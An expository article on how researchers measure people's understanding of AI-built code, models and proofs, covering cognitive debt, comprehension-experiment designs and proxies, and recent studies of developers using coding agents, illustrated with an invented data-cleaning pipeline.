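# Measuring how well humans understand AI-built systems

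## What it means to understand a system that AI built

Researchers have studied how programmers understand programs since the 1970s, mostly hoping to make code cheaper to maintain. The subject has widened now that AI systems produce much of what people have to maintain. An AI-built system is software, a trained model or a research result that AI systems largely designed or produced. Measuring how well people understand one means using tests or records to find out whether they could predict its behaviour, explain why it works, repair it or rebuild it. The methods come from software engineering, psychology and educational testing. Before using any of them, researchers have to decide what "understand" covers, because two tests of comprehension can rank the same people in opposite orders.

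*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team on an entrepreneurship course taught by Storey, who works on software engineering at the University of Victoria. She presents the team as an example of how fast small teams can now work with generative AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey looked into the problem with them, she found that nobody on the team could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's reading of one team, and hurried students lost track of their own code long before AI. But it does show that software can be good enough to ship even when the people responsible for it can't explain it.

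In *The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA*, a programmer who signs himself tgmerritt describes a similar case. He submitted a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor, to an open-source library that several AI serving systems use. The kernel passes all six of its correctness tests, but he says he does not know CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing such programs, and cannot explain from first principles what one of the chip's instructions does. Presumably an AI tool supplied the knowledge he lacked. People disagree about whether anyone needs to understand code that passes its tests, but these tests do not measure how well he understands the kernel.

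People may still understand a system that AI helped build. OpenAI used its models to improve the circuits of Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and estimates that the changes cut cell area by about 13% in one unit and 10% in another. The company can say where the savings arose, down to a multiplier that now needs one clock cycle instead of two. According to Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, experts confirmed that many of the optimisations were to be expected, while about twenty would have taken another month to find. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which sells the models, but it is plausible that AI shortened the search and people could follow the result. It is harder to judge how well people understand the chip's software. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes kernels that resemble assembly code, some of them about 3,000 lines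 long, and says that OpenAI's coding agent Codex could write working ones without help from the company's kernel engineers. Correctness checks support these kernels, but the results would be the same whether an engineer understood the code fully or not at all.

### Program text, trained models and research results

What there is to understand depends on the kind of system. Each line of code has a defined meaning, so a patient reader can in principle trace any behaviour back to the statements that cause it, but the volume of code makes this hard.

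A trained model has no such text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, and no person chooses the individual values. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than in traditional software and are "sort of growing" the model. Laboratories therefore give the model tasks and watch what it does, and interpretability researchers try to work out its internal mechanism. The training program is ordinary text, but an engineer who knows every line of it may still have little idea how the finished model will respond to an unusual request.

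Understanding a research result means understanding a claim and the grounds for it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that it did not yet teach much. Tristan Buckmaster, who works in the same field, said they had hoped for new tools for understanding complicated fluid behaviour, which would be useful for studying turbulence and the lift of aircraft. Knowing that the proof is correct does not give them those tools. The NPR report appeared weeks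 after the announcement, so it describes an early stage of understanding, and long proofs by humans also normally take time to understand.

### Four abilities that come apart

Tests of understanding measure one or more of four abilities: predicting what a system will do, explaining it, changing or repairing it, and reproducing it. What each involves depends on the system.

| Ability | Program text | Trained model | Research result |
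|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | State the output for a new input | State how the model will answer a new prompt | Say whether the result holds in a neighbouring case |
| Explaining | Say how the code reaches its output, and why it takes that form | Say what made the model answer as it did | Give the main idea in one's own words |
| Changing or repairing | Alter a rule, or find a fault, without breaking other parts | Remove an unwanted behaviour and keep the rest | Close a gap or relax an assumption |
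| Reproducing | Write the program again from its purpose | Train a model with the same behaviour | Derive the result again without the manuscript |

These are easier to tell apart in an invented example. Suppose a company uses ten Python files to clean web pages before training a language model on them. `fetch.py` reads the raw pages, `decode.py` repairs garbled characters, `language.py` keeps pages in English, `length.py` drops very short ones, `blocklist.py` drops pages from banned sites, `privacy.py` masks email addresses and telephone numbers, `quality.py` scores each page, `dedup.py` removes near-copies, `report.py` counts what each step removed, and `run.py` calls the other nine in order. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code rather than only suggesting it, wrote most of the lines. Three engineers maintain the files. Ana wrote the original instructions to the agent,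 Ben joined after the first release, and Chen looks after the nightly runs.

Take `dedup.py`. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and compares two pages, with sets of runs A and B, by the ratio

J = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B or both).

If J is 0.8 or more, the file removes whichever page came later. Ben has read the documentation and explains that the file drops a page when four fifths of it matches an earlier one. Given two pages of 100 runs each, with 85 in common, he wrongly predicts that the later page will be removed. The two pages contain 100 + 100 − 85 = 115 distinct runs, so J is 85/115, or about 0.74, and both pages stay. Ana has never opened the file, but she has looked through thousands of its results and has the impression that about nine tenths of the text must match. She correctly predicts that both pages will stay when they share 85 runs and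 that the later one will be removed when they share 92 (92/108 is about 0.85), but she can't explain why.

Chen can do neither, but when the file stops removing pages one night, he goes back through the version history until he finds a version that removes the usual number, restores it, and gets the pipeline working again. Ben could write a new duplicate remover in an afternoon because the technique is standard, but if he followed his own account of the rule, it would remove pages that the current file keeps. Ana would do best on a test of prediction and Chen on a repair exercise, while an examiner who listened to explanations would probably prefer Ben.

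### Levels, and the reasons behind a design

Within any one of these abilities, a person may understand some levels of the system and miss others. From the lowest up, the levels are: what each line does, what each file is for (its purpose), how the files depend on one another (the architecture), and why this design was chosen over others (the reasons). For example, `run.py` might sort pages by quality score just before it calls `dedup.py`, so that deduplication keeps the better copy of each page. Nothing in `dedup.py` shows that it depends on this order. An engineer who deleted the sort to save time would see no error message, and the training set would slowly fill with the worse copies. By Storey's account, her students had lost their understanding of the architecture and the reasons.

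The psychologist Nancy Pennington tested the distinction between text and purpose experimentally in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1987). Drawing on research into how people read prose, she separated two mental models, the internal pictures people use to predict, explain and change a system. The program model represents the text, meaning the order of operations and the conditions under which control passes elsewhere. The situation model represents what the program is about in the world, meaning its goals and how meaningful data moves through it. Professional programmers who had just studied an unfamiliar program answered questions about control flow better than questions about function, but the balance shifted towards function after they modified it. These programmers started from the text, whereas someone who directs a coding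 agent starts from the purpose and may never read the text. Because that person may not learn in the usual order, a test built around one model could badly misjudge someone who has mainly the other.

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, considered reasons central to understanding a program. *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) treats the programmers' "theory" as the main product of programming, with the program text as a by-product. Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory meant being able to do certain things intelligently and to explain and defend them. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate its parts to the real-world affairs it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and respond well to a requested change by seeing how the new requirement resembles what the program already does.

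Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine. One group built it, and a second group set out to extend it using the full program text, the documentation and the first group's advice. The second group repeatedly proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The first group saw at once how to do the same job within the existing structure. Naur concluded that documents cannot convey a program's theory, and that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. His evidence is a few cases from his own experience, with no measurements, and it is too weak to support the claim that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone. The story does show that people can have ample documentation and still understand a program poorly.

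AI authorship challenges Naur's view in a new way, because he assumed that whoever wrote the program had the theory. If the agent chose the value 0.8 in `dedup.py`, there may be no human reason to recover. Ana can ask the agent afterwards and will get a plausible answer, but it may not match what produced the number. Storey advises teams to record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

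Teams can also divide the levels between people and machines deliberately. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a chip for which engineers state the work in terms of data, communication and synchronisation, and AI then optimises how the chip places and schedules it. Engineers who work this way could understand the architecture very well but the individual lines of code poorly. A single score for "understanding the kernel" would hide that difference.

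### Knowing that, and understanding why

Philosophers call what the mathematicians missed in the Navier–Stokes proof "understanding why." Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), distinguishes understanding why something is so from knowing that it is so, and even from knowing why on someone else's word. She was writing about ethics, but her account also applies to AI-built systems. A person who understands why can follow an explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. If Ben learns from an agent's summary that the sort protects the better copies, he knows why the sort is there. An examiner could test whether he understands why by proposing to sort by date instead and asking him to work out what would happen. Paulina Sliwa has argued against Hills that understanding why is simply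 knowing why. Their disagreement matters less for testing than for philosophy, because an examiner can observe the abilities Hills lists whichever view is right.

Henk de Regt's criterion in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) is closer to prediction. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. By this criterion, Ana's feel for `dedup.py` deserves some credit, while an engineer who can only get the answer by running the file deserves none. Catherine Elgin adds in *True Enough* (2017) that understanding can make use of statements that are strictly false. For example, physicists understand gases partly through an ideal gas that does not exist. An engineer's simplified picture of a pipeline may also be wrong in detail and still be useful, so a test that deducts marks for every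 departure from the code will undervalue good simplifications. Ben's "four fifths" is also a simplification, and it does no harm when used to describe the pipeline to a visitor, but it does when used to set the threshold.

### Degrees of understanding, and cognitive debt

Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) define comprehension as how far a person has succeeded in inferring the meaning of source code, judged against the task in hand. Saying that Ben understands 70% of the pipeline means little unless we also name the task. Chen, for example, needs to know which file has failed and how to restore it. A lawyer who asks whether telephone numbers can reach the training set needs a thorough answer about `privacy.py` and nothing about the other nine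 files.

The same relation between what people grasp and what a job demands gives cognitive debt its meaning. The term is the gap between the understanding people have of a system and the understanding their work on it requires. Oertel and colleagues take a version of this from Tavantzis and colleagues, who count future work as well as present work and apply the idea to individuals and teams alike. For a given task t one can write

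debt(t) = understanding required for t − understanding available for t,

and count it as zero where the available understanding suffices. Say that changing the duplicate threshold safely requires four facts: the ratio divides by the union, a page is removed only if it came later, the sort decides which page comes later, and `report.py` repeats the number 0.8 in its summary. An engineer who knows one of the four has a gap of three. The arithmetic is only as good as the list, and no one has a common unit in which to add up gaps across tasks. Still, the subtraction makes one thing plain that the metaphor hides: debt can rise while everybody's knowledge stays the same. If the company decides to admit German pages, the work suddenly requires knowledge of `language.py` that nobody needed the week before.

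Other authors use "cognitive debt" differently. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the phrase in a study of brain activity during essay writing, where it referred to weaker mental engagement among ChatGPT users. Storey uses it only for a property of teams. Because the meanings differ, a figure for cognitive debt from one of these lines of work can't be applied to another.

### From understanding to a score

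Researchers cannot measure understanding directly, so they use a comprehension proxy, an observable task and score that stand in for it, such as the time a person takes to predict an output. Construct validity is how well the score reflects what it is meant to measure.

Oertel and colleagues had 35 participants write one short Java method themselves, produce another with the help of a language model, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted small faults in all three pieces of code, for example by turning a plus into a minus, and recorded how many faults each participant found and how fast. The researchers chose this proxy because the task is the same whoever wrote the code, it is easy to mark, and such faults can be planted in any solution. Those are good reasons, but the task also rewards memory. A person who typed a line ten minutes ago may notice that it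 has changed without reasoning about what it does, and the researchers note that participants can compare their own code with what they remember writing. Since each task involved a single method, the score also reveals little about how well participants understand architecture. It is a reasonable proxy for line-level understanding, but not a measure of whether a person has a theory of the program in Naur's sense.

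Reliability is a separate matter, the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if one repeated it. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as

r = variance of T / variance of X.

A test's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed √r, where r is the test's reliability. If a test with five planted faults had a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with even a perfect measure of repair skill could reach only about 0.71. Doubling the test to ten comparable faults would raise its reliability to 2r/(1 + r), or about 0.67. For spoken or written explanations, the error comes partly from the markers, so researchers have two people mark the same answers and check how far they agree. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid. For example, counting the lines in `dedup.py` gives the same result every time but doesn't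 measure how well Ben understands the code.

Test results also depend on whether participants expect the test. Oertel and colleagues didn't tell participants about the comprehension task until the coding was over, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. In earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who handed mental work to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost vanished for those who knew the test was coming. A surprise examination of Ana, Ben and Chen would therefore show what they learned from ordinary work, rather than what they can learn when they try, which an announced one would show.

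The last choice is whether to allow AI help. An unaided test measures what people know on their own. An aided test measures what they can work out with an AI system, which is how many engineers work. The results can differ. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues in which developers who let the AI direct the work performed well only while they had it, and struggled with comprehension questions and with transfer to new tasks. Unaided scores matter most where the agent might be unavailable or is itself under suspicion. Aided scores are closer to daily practice but harder to interpret, since the AI may have supplied the correct answers. If Ana and the agent together answer nine out of ten questions about the pipeline, an examiner should put the same ten to the agent alone, because if it also gets nine, the joint score is no evidence of what Ana understands.

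## How program comprehension experiments test understanding

In a program comprehension experiment, researchers give people some code and a task that should be impossible without understanding it, then score how they do. Most researchers in this field study what makes code easy or hard to understand, rather than how well a particular person understands a particular system. Anyone who tests the engineers behind an AI-built system therefore has to borrow methods that were mostly meant for comparing pieces of code.

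### One experiment from start to finish

In 2019 Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues tested whether the names in a program affect how quickly people understand it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) uses this study to illustrate the choices every such experiment involves. Hofmeister's team wrote their own short pieces of code, using full words, abbreviations or single letters as names. They recruited professional C# developers through social networks and industry conferences, and ran the experiment online. Each developer looked for a defect in each of six snippets, drawn from a pool of 18 versions. The researchers timed the search, and developers found defects faster when the names were full words.

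A different choice at any of these steps could have changed the result. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes problems that can arise from the choice of code alone. One published listing has 22 lines but does little more than add to an integer, so a comprehension test using it would mostly measure how fast people find the one line that matters. A test using a textbook sorting algorithm may show only whether readers recognise it. Variable names can also mislead readers. Avidan and Feitelson showed people six real library functions, either with the original variable names or with letters such as a, b and c. For three of the functions, the names made no significant difference to how long people took, and all the mistakes occurred in the versions with the original names.

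An examiner who wanted to test Ben on `dedup.py` would have a similar problem. The file computes a standard ratio, the Jaccard index. If the function that computes it is named `jaccard`, Ben may be able to state the formula from memory. If the examiner renames the function `f`, Ben has to read the code, but it is no longer code a colleague would write.

### Comparing groups, or people with themselves

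To find out whether the names in code matter, researchers have to compare people's performance on versions of a program with different names. In a between-subjects design, each participant works with only one version, for example one that uses words as names or one that uses single letters. One group may contain better programmers, so researchers should balance the groups by experience or skill. Wyrich and colleagues found 25 experiments with this design, and the researchers had balanced the groups in only six of them.

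In a within-subjects design, such as Hofmeister's, every participant works under every condition. A slow reader is slow under all of them, so differences between people affect the comparison much less. Of the 94 experiments that Wyrich's team classified, 69 had this design. Task order matters in these experiments because people speed up with practice and slow down when tired, yet in about a third of the 69 the researchers neither randomised nor balanced the order.

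A crossover design is a within-subjects design in which participants go through the conditions in different orders. Suppose that code with words as names takes 100 seconds to understand, code with letters as names takes 120, and practice saves 20 seconds on whichever comes second. If everyone starts with words, both conditions average 100 seconds and the effect of the names disappears. If half the participants start with letters, that half takes 120 seconds on letters and then 80 on words. Across all participants, words then average 90 seconds and letters 110, which recovers the true difference of 20.

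This works only if practice helps equally in both orders. If starting with words saved people 40 seconds on the letters version, but starting with letters saved only 20 on the words version, the averages would be 90 and 100, and the researchers would see only half the effect. They call this carryover. In a drug trial, doctors can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but programmers can't unlearn what they have just read. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% included carryover in their statistical model. All 67 came from papers that cited guidelines on analysing such designs, so the field as a whole probably does worse.

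With more conditions, balancing soon becomes difficult. Oertel and colleagues had three conditions and three programming tasks, which they could pair in six ways and present in six orders. That makes 36 possible sequences, and they had only 35 participants. They balanced the pairings by participants' self-reported experience and skill, and randomised the order.

### What participants have to do

Wyrich's team sorted the tasks in 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, Chaparro and colleagues, 2026) extended the counts to March 2026. The table lists the main kinds of task, with an example of each from `dedup.py`. A study with several tasks counts in several rows.

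| Task | Example | Studies to 2019 | Studies to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | Which of two matching pages does the file keep? | 33 | 37 |
| Predict the output | Which pages remain if two pages of 100 runs share 85? | 26 | 30 |
| Summarise the code | Describe what the file does | 22 | 25 |
| Rate how comprehensible the code is | Give it a mark from 1 to 5 | 10 | 13 |
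| Find a bug | Notice that the ratio divides by the wrong number | 7 | 9 |
| Recall the code | Write the file out from memory | 7 | 7 |
| Fix a bug | Make the file keep the earlier page again | 3 | 4 |
| Extend the code | Add an exception for very short pages | 3 | 4 |

Output prediction is convenient because anyone can check the answer by running the code, and researchers can collect many answers quickly. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) lists an experiment on confusing patterns in C in which 73 people made 6,069 predictions. But a person can trace a program line by line and reach the correct output without knowing what the program is for. Summaries come closer to testing whether people understand a program's purpose, but somebody has to grade them. When pairs of graders scored summaries from 1 to 5 for Arvan and colleagues, their agreement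 was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Wyrich and colleagues are sceptical of recall as a test, since people can recite code without understanding it and often forget the exact lines of code they understand. They also object to testing comprehension by having people fix or extend code, because those tasks take other problem-solving skills as well. That is a serious drawback for a researcher comparing two naming styles. It matters less to a company that needs to know whether Chen can repair the pipeline, because he needs those other skills too.

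### Correctness, time, ratings and physiological signals

Correctness is the most common measure, used in 80 studies by March 2026. Time was used in 50, participants' own ratings in 37 and physiological measures in 30. Researchers who measure time usually assume that people who answer correctly and quickly have understood the code better.

Physiological measures were rare before 2010, but over a quarter of the studies from 2010 to 2019 included them. An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and EEG measures electrical activity through the scalp. In *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), 32 novices did 16 short tasks while an eye tracker recorded them. Moving lines of code into a separate, named method could increase the novices' visual effort and disrupt their comprehension. Most eye-tracking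 researchers work with positions on the screen, but *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (2026) relates success to how the gaze moves between parts of the code, such as methods.

People may look at a line of code for a long time because it confuses them or because they have correctly seen that it is important, so researchers have to compare eye-tracking recordings with another score. The two don't always match. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes an experiment with 62 participants in which highlighting the scope of code blocks changed how people moved their eyes but made no lasting difference to their comprehension.

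Brain imaging has similar limits. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) analyses an experiment in which Siegmund and colleagues compared people's brain activity when they worked through code from the bottom up and when they could rely on cues to its meaning. The comparison may help explain how people understand programs, but it doesn't give an examiner a pass mark. Wyrich and colleagues regarded the physiological studies up to 2019 as largely feasibility studies, in which researchers were still checking whether the signals correlated with conventional scores.

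### Checking the measures against experts

Arvan and colleagues asked which common measures agree with professional engineers' judgement. They chose eight Java methods (named blocks of code that do one job) from open-source projects. Each was 18 to 22 lines long and could stand alone. One checked whether a project name was valid, and another computed an angle from two coordinates.

Five engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, ranked the eight methods from easiest to hardest to understand. They used the Delphi method, in which experts first judge separately, then read one another's anonymized reasons and revise their answers. Of the 28 possible pairs of methods, the experts agreed on the order of 13 after the first round and 21 after the third. The researchers averaged the final rankings into one.

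They then recruited 44 computer science undergraduates, each of whom worked through all eight methods in a random order. For each method, the students described what it did, gave its output for a stated input, answered a question about its syntax and rated the difficulty. They could see the code throughout but could not use AI or search the web. Combining these tasks with different measures gave 14 proxies. For each proxy, the researchers averaged the students' results, ranked the methods and correlated that ranking with the experts'. These were some of the results:

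| Proxy | Correlation with the expert ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness on the syntax question | −0.37 |

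The paper's introduction describes rating scales as only weakly correlated with the experts' judgement, but the correlations of 0.50 and 0.64 look stronger than that, and the results section calls them moderate. The negative correlation for syntax questions means that students tended to answer more of them correctly on the methods that experts found harder. This is plausible because a person can locate a condition in code without understanding what the code does.

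The coefficient is Kendall's τ. If C pairs of methods come in the same order in both rankings, D pairs come in opposite orders and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / 28.

A value of 0.86 therefore means that the students' times put 26 of the 28 pairs in the experts' order. A value of 0.79 means 25, so the top two proxies differ by one pair. The experts were evenly split on one pair, with two putting the fourth method before the fifth, two doing the reverse, and one calling it a tie. Reversing that pair in the reference ranking would raise or lower the top coefficients by 0.07.

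The top result is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 40,320 ways to order eight methods, only 35, or about one in 1,150, differ from the experts' order in two pairs or fewer. Because this was the best of 14 proxies, the odds of getting a match this close by chance rise to roughly one in 80.

The strength of the relationship is much less certain. A common approximation transforms the coefficient into

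z = ½ ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)),

which has a standard error of about √(0.437/(n − 4)) for n items. With eight methods, a τ of 0.86 has a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.96. A Pearson correlation of the same size, which has a larger standard error, would have an interval of about 0.39 to 0.97. For the task-difficulty rating, the interval for τ runs from about 0.11 to 0.89, and for correctness on syntax from about −0.78 to 0.25. These are rough figures, because the approximation is poor for so few items, and the eight methods are not a random sample of all code. They still show that the study can't establish how much better output times are than ratings.

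The study also used only one output question and one syntax question per method, so an awkward input could make an easy method look difficult. The researchers drafted candidate questions with ChatGPT, checked them, and chose among them at random. The order of the proxies stayed much the same when the researchers used individual experts' rankings instead of the average, but that check used the same eight methods and questions. The study gives good reason to prefer output prediction to syntax questions, but not to treat 0.86 as a general figure.

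### Difficult code and capable people

Even a perfect ranking of the methods would leave open how well any one student understood them. The time that student i takes to predict the output of method j can be written as

tᵢⱼ = m + pᵢ + dⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here m is the overall average, pᵢ is how much slower or faster the student is than others, dⱼ is how much the method adds or subtracts, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. Averaging over all the students leaves the differences in d, which the experts ranked. Someone examining engineers cares about p, which depends on understanding as well as reading speed, caution and skill at mental arithmetic.

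The same study hints that time may be a poor way to compare people, even if it is a good way to compare code. Students who considered themselves better programmers than their classmates, or more experienced in object-oriented programming, predicted more outputs correctly. But no measure of self-rated experience was significantly related to how long the predictions took. Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, and the researchers ran dozens of statistical tests, so a few would look significant by chance.

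The choice of score can also decide whether a person appears to do well. Suppose Ben and a comparison group each predict the outputs of eight small functions from the pipeline, and both get six right. The group takes 60 seconds on every question. Ben takes 40 seconds on each question he gets right and 180 seconds on each of the two he gets wrong. He is faster than the group if the score counts only the time on correct answers, but slower if it counts all eight, because his average rises to 75 seconds.

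| Score | Ben | Comparison group | Ben's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Level |
| Average time per question | 75 seconds | 60 seconds | Worse |
| Average time on correct answers | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | Better |

Another way to calculate time to a correct answer is to divide the total time by the number of correct answers. That gives 100 seconds for Ben and 80 for the group, so he now looks worse than the group. The version in the table, which Arvan's team used as one of its proxies, ignores the time people spend on questions they get wrong, so it can overrate someone who succeeds only on the easy ones. An examiner would do better to report correctness and time separately, and to find out what was difficult about the two functions that Ben got wrong.

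### Who takes part, and what they read

Of the 95 studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed, 53.7% used only students and 9.5% used only professionals. The median study had 34 participants. Researchers disagree about how much the use of students matters. Several comparisons have found little difference between students and professionals, especially when the students had training or the technique was new to both groups. But eye-tracking studies suggest that experts jump between the relevant parts of a program, while novices tend to read it in order.

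*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared how 62 undergraduates and 42 professionals fixed bugs in the same Java version of Pac-Man, without AI. The students fixed a larger share of their bugs, but they had taken two training sessions in bug fixing and had 40 uninterrupted minutes for four bugs. The professionals had 45 minutes for six bugs, with three interruptions that imitated messages from a customer or manager. If everyone took exactly ten minutes per bug, a student would fix all four bugs and a professional would fix four out of six. The student would also score higher on the study's measure of speed, at 6 bugs an hour against 5.3. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which group understood the program better.

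Arvan and colleagues' results offer some support for using students to rank code by difficulty, since the students' output times closely matched the professionals' ranking. The results don't show that students and professionals understand code equally well, because the professionals didn't take the timed tests.

The code is usually short. Some researchers in the Wyrich review used snippets of 3 to 24 lines, and others aimed for 50 to 100. Only three of the 95 studies included closed-source code from industry. *GazePrinter* describes a larger experiment, in which 34 programmers worked for up to 90 minutes on a Java project of 59,000 lines. Those who had a tool for visualising the program's execution were faster and more accurate. Feitelson points out that comprehension builds up over time, so a short session can at best capture one step of it. A test on `dedup.py` alone would not show whether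 an engineer knows that the file depends on the sort in `run.py`.

None of the 95 studies investigated whether comprehension affects anything else, such as how accurately people estimate the effort a change will take. A company therefore can't use them to learn whether engineers with higher scores make safer changes.

Finally, researchers have nearly always tested people on code that somebody else wrote. Oertel and colleagues found that none of the same 95 studies measured how well participants understood their own code. The closest was a field study by Sedano, which tested a way of improving code on programs that participants had written themselves. Programming teachers do ask students about their own code, and Krüger and Hebig have questioned developers about systems they had worked on. Ana's case falls between these two situations, because she didn't write `dedup.py` or open it but did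 instruct the agent.

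## What comprehension tests show when AI wrote the code

Several research groups have tested how well people understand code after working on it with an AI tool. On questions about code they had just produced, people who relied on AI usually did worse than those who had written more of it themselves, but there was no clear difference on questions about code that already existed. These experiments are small, and the tests range from recognising a function's name to finding a wrong sign, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test.

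### Questions generated from a person's own code

It is hard to prepare a comprehension test on code that doesn't exist until the participant finishes writing it. Programming teachers had the same problem with students' exercises, and in 2021 Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva proposed generating questions about each student's program automatically. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, used language models to do this for 54 computer science students at two American colleges.

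Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was a coding agent that edited the student's files and let the student accept or reject the changes. The other was a chatbot that had no access to the student's code and gave only syntax help and short generic snippets, so students had to write the program themselves. The researchers did not include a group without AI, partly because people in such groups often use AI anyway.

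The students then answered 12 questions without access to their files, three of each kind in the table below. For the first two kinds, the software picked names or snippets from the student's code and GPT-5.2 invented plausible alternatives. For the other two, the researchers wrote templates and GPT-5.2 filled them in with lines from the student's code. In one template, the program uses an identifier, such as `status`, to find the text on the page that shows whose turn it is. The student has to work out what would happen if only the identifier on the page changed, for example to `game-status`, and the correct answer is that the text would stop updating.

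| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

Guessing would get half of the snippet questions right, so the agent users did little better than chance at recognising their own code. The gap between the groups is largest on these questions, but it may overstate the difference in understanding, since people who write their own loops can recognise their habits without thinking about what the loop does. The gap on purpose questions is better evidence, because the students were shown the snippet and had to say what it was for.

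The lack of a gap on the last kind of question is harder to explain. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The first explanation is not very convincing, since chatbot users scored lower on these questions than on any other kind. Students may have worked out the answers from the snippets and general knowledge of web pages, although the purpose questions displayed snippets too. A real difference is also possible, since the standard errors give a 95% interval from about 18 percentage points worse for agent users to about 17 points better.

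Generated questions could be unfair if one group's code produced easier ones. The researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors in either group's questions. Two students who tried some of the questions without seeing the code scored below chance, so the wording didn't give the answers away. Comprehension scores also had little relation to how complete a student's website was. These checks make a large bias unlikely, although students with different programs never get quite the same questions.

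### Searching for planted faults

In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues described earlier, every participant looked for planted faults in a self-written, an AI-produced and an unseen Java method. The first two methods contained four faults each, and the unseen one contained five. The participants included students, academic staff and some professional developers. The AI tool was Qwen3-32B, a chat model that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off.

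| Measure | Self-written | Produced with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per fault found | 37 s | 60 s | 109 s |
| Time per fault, estimated by the statistical model | 33 s | 42 s | 87 s |

The first three rows are plain averages. The researchers tested only the time per fault for statistical significance, using a model that accounts for differences between participants, tasks and task order. They estimated that people needed 22% less time per fault in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with AI (p = 0.043). The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be negligible or substantial. The paper also reports that participants found 11% more faults on average in their own code, but this difference was not tested for significance.

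The difference between AI-produced and unseen code is much clearer. Participants needed 52% less time per fault in code they had produced with AI than in unseen code (interval about 40% to 62%). They evidently learned something by prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program. Some of the advantage probably came from knowing the problem rather than the code, since they had spent about 15 minutes working on that task and had only read the description of the task for the unseen code.

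Time per fault has a weakness as a score. When a participant found no faults, the researchers used the total time spent searching. Someone who gave up after a minute without finding anything would score 60 seconds, the same as someone who found all four faults in four minutes.

### How much of the gap is memory

Participants in the fault-finding experiment said, for each fault they marked, whether they had noticed it because they remembered the original line. They said this of about 59% of the 124 faults they found in self-written code and 34% of the 112 they found in AI-produced code, or roughly 74 and 38 faults. They found the other faults, about 50 in self-written code and 74 in AI-produced code, in some other way.

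People therefore found more faults in code they had written only because they remembered some of the lines. They had no need to reason about a line they remembered, so the test can't show whether they reasoned better or worse about their own code. Ana has never opened `dedup.py`, so if an examiner planted faults in it, her score would depend much less on memory than the score of someone who had typed the file that morning.

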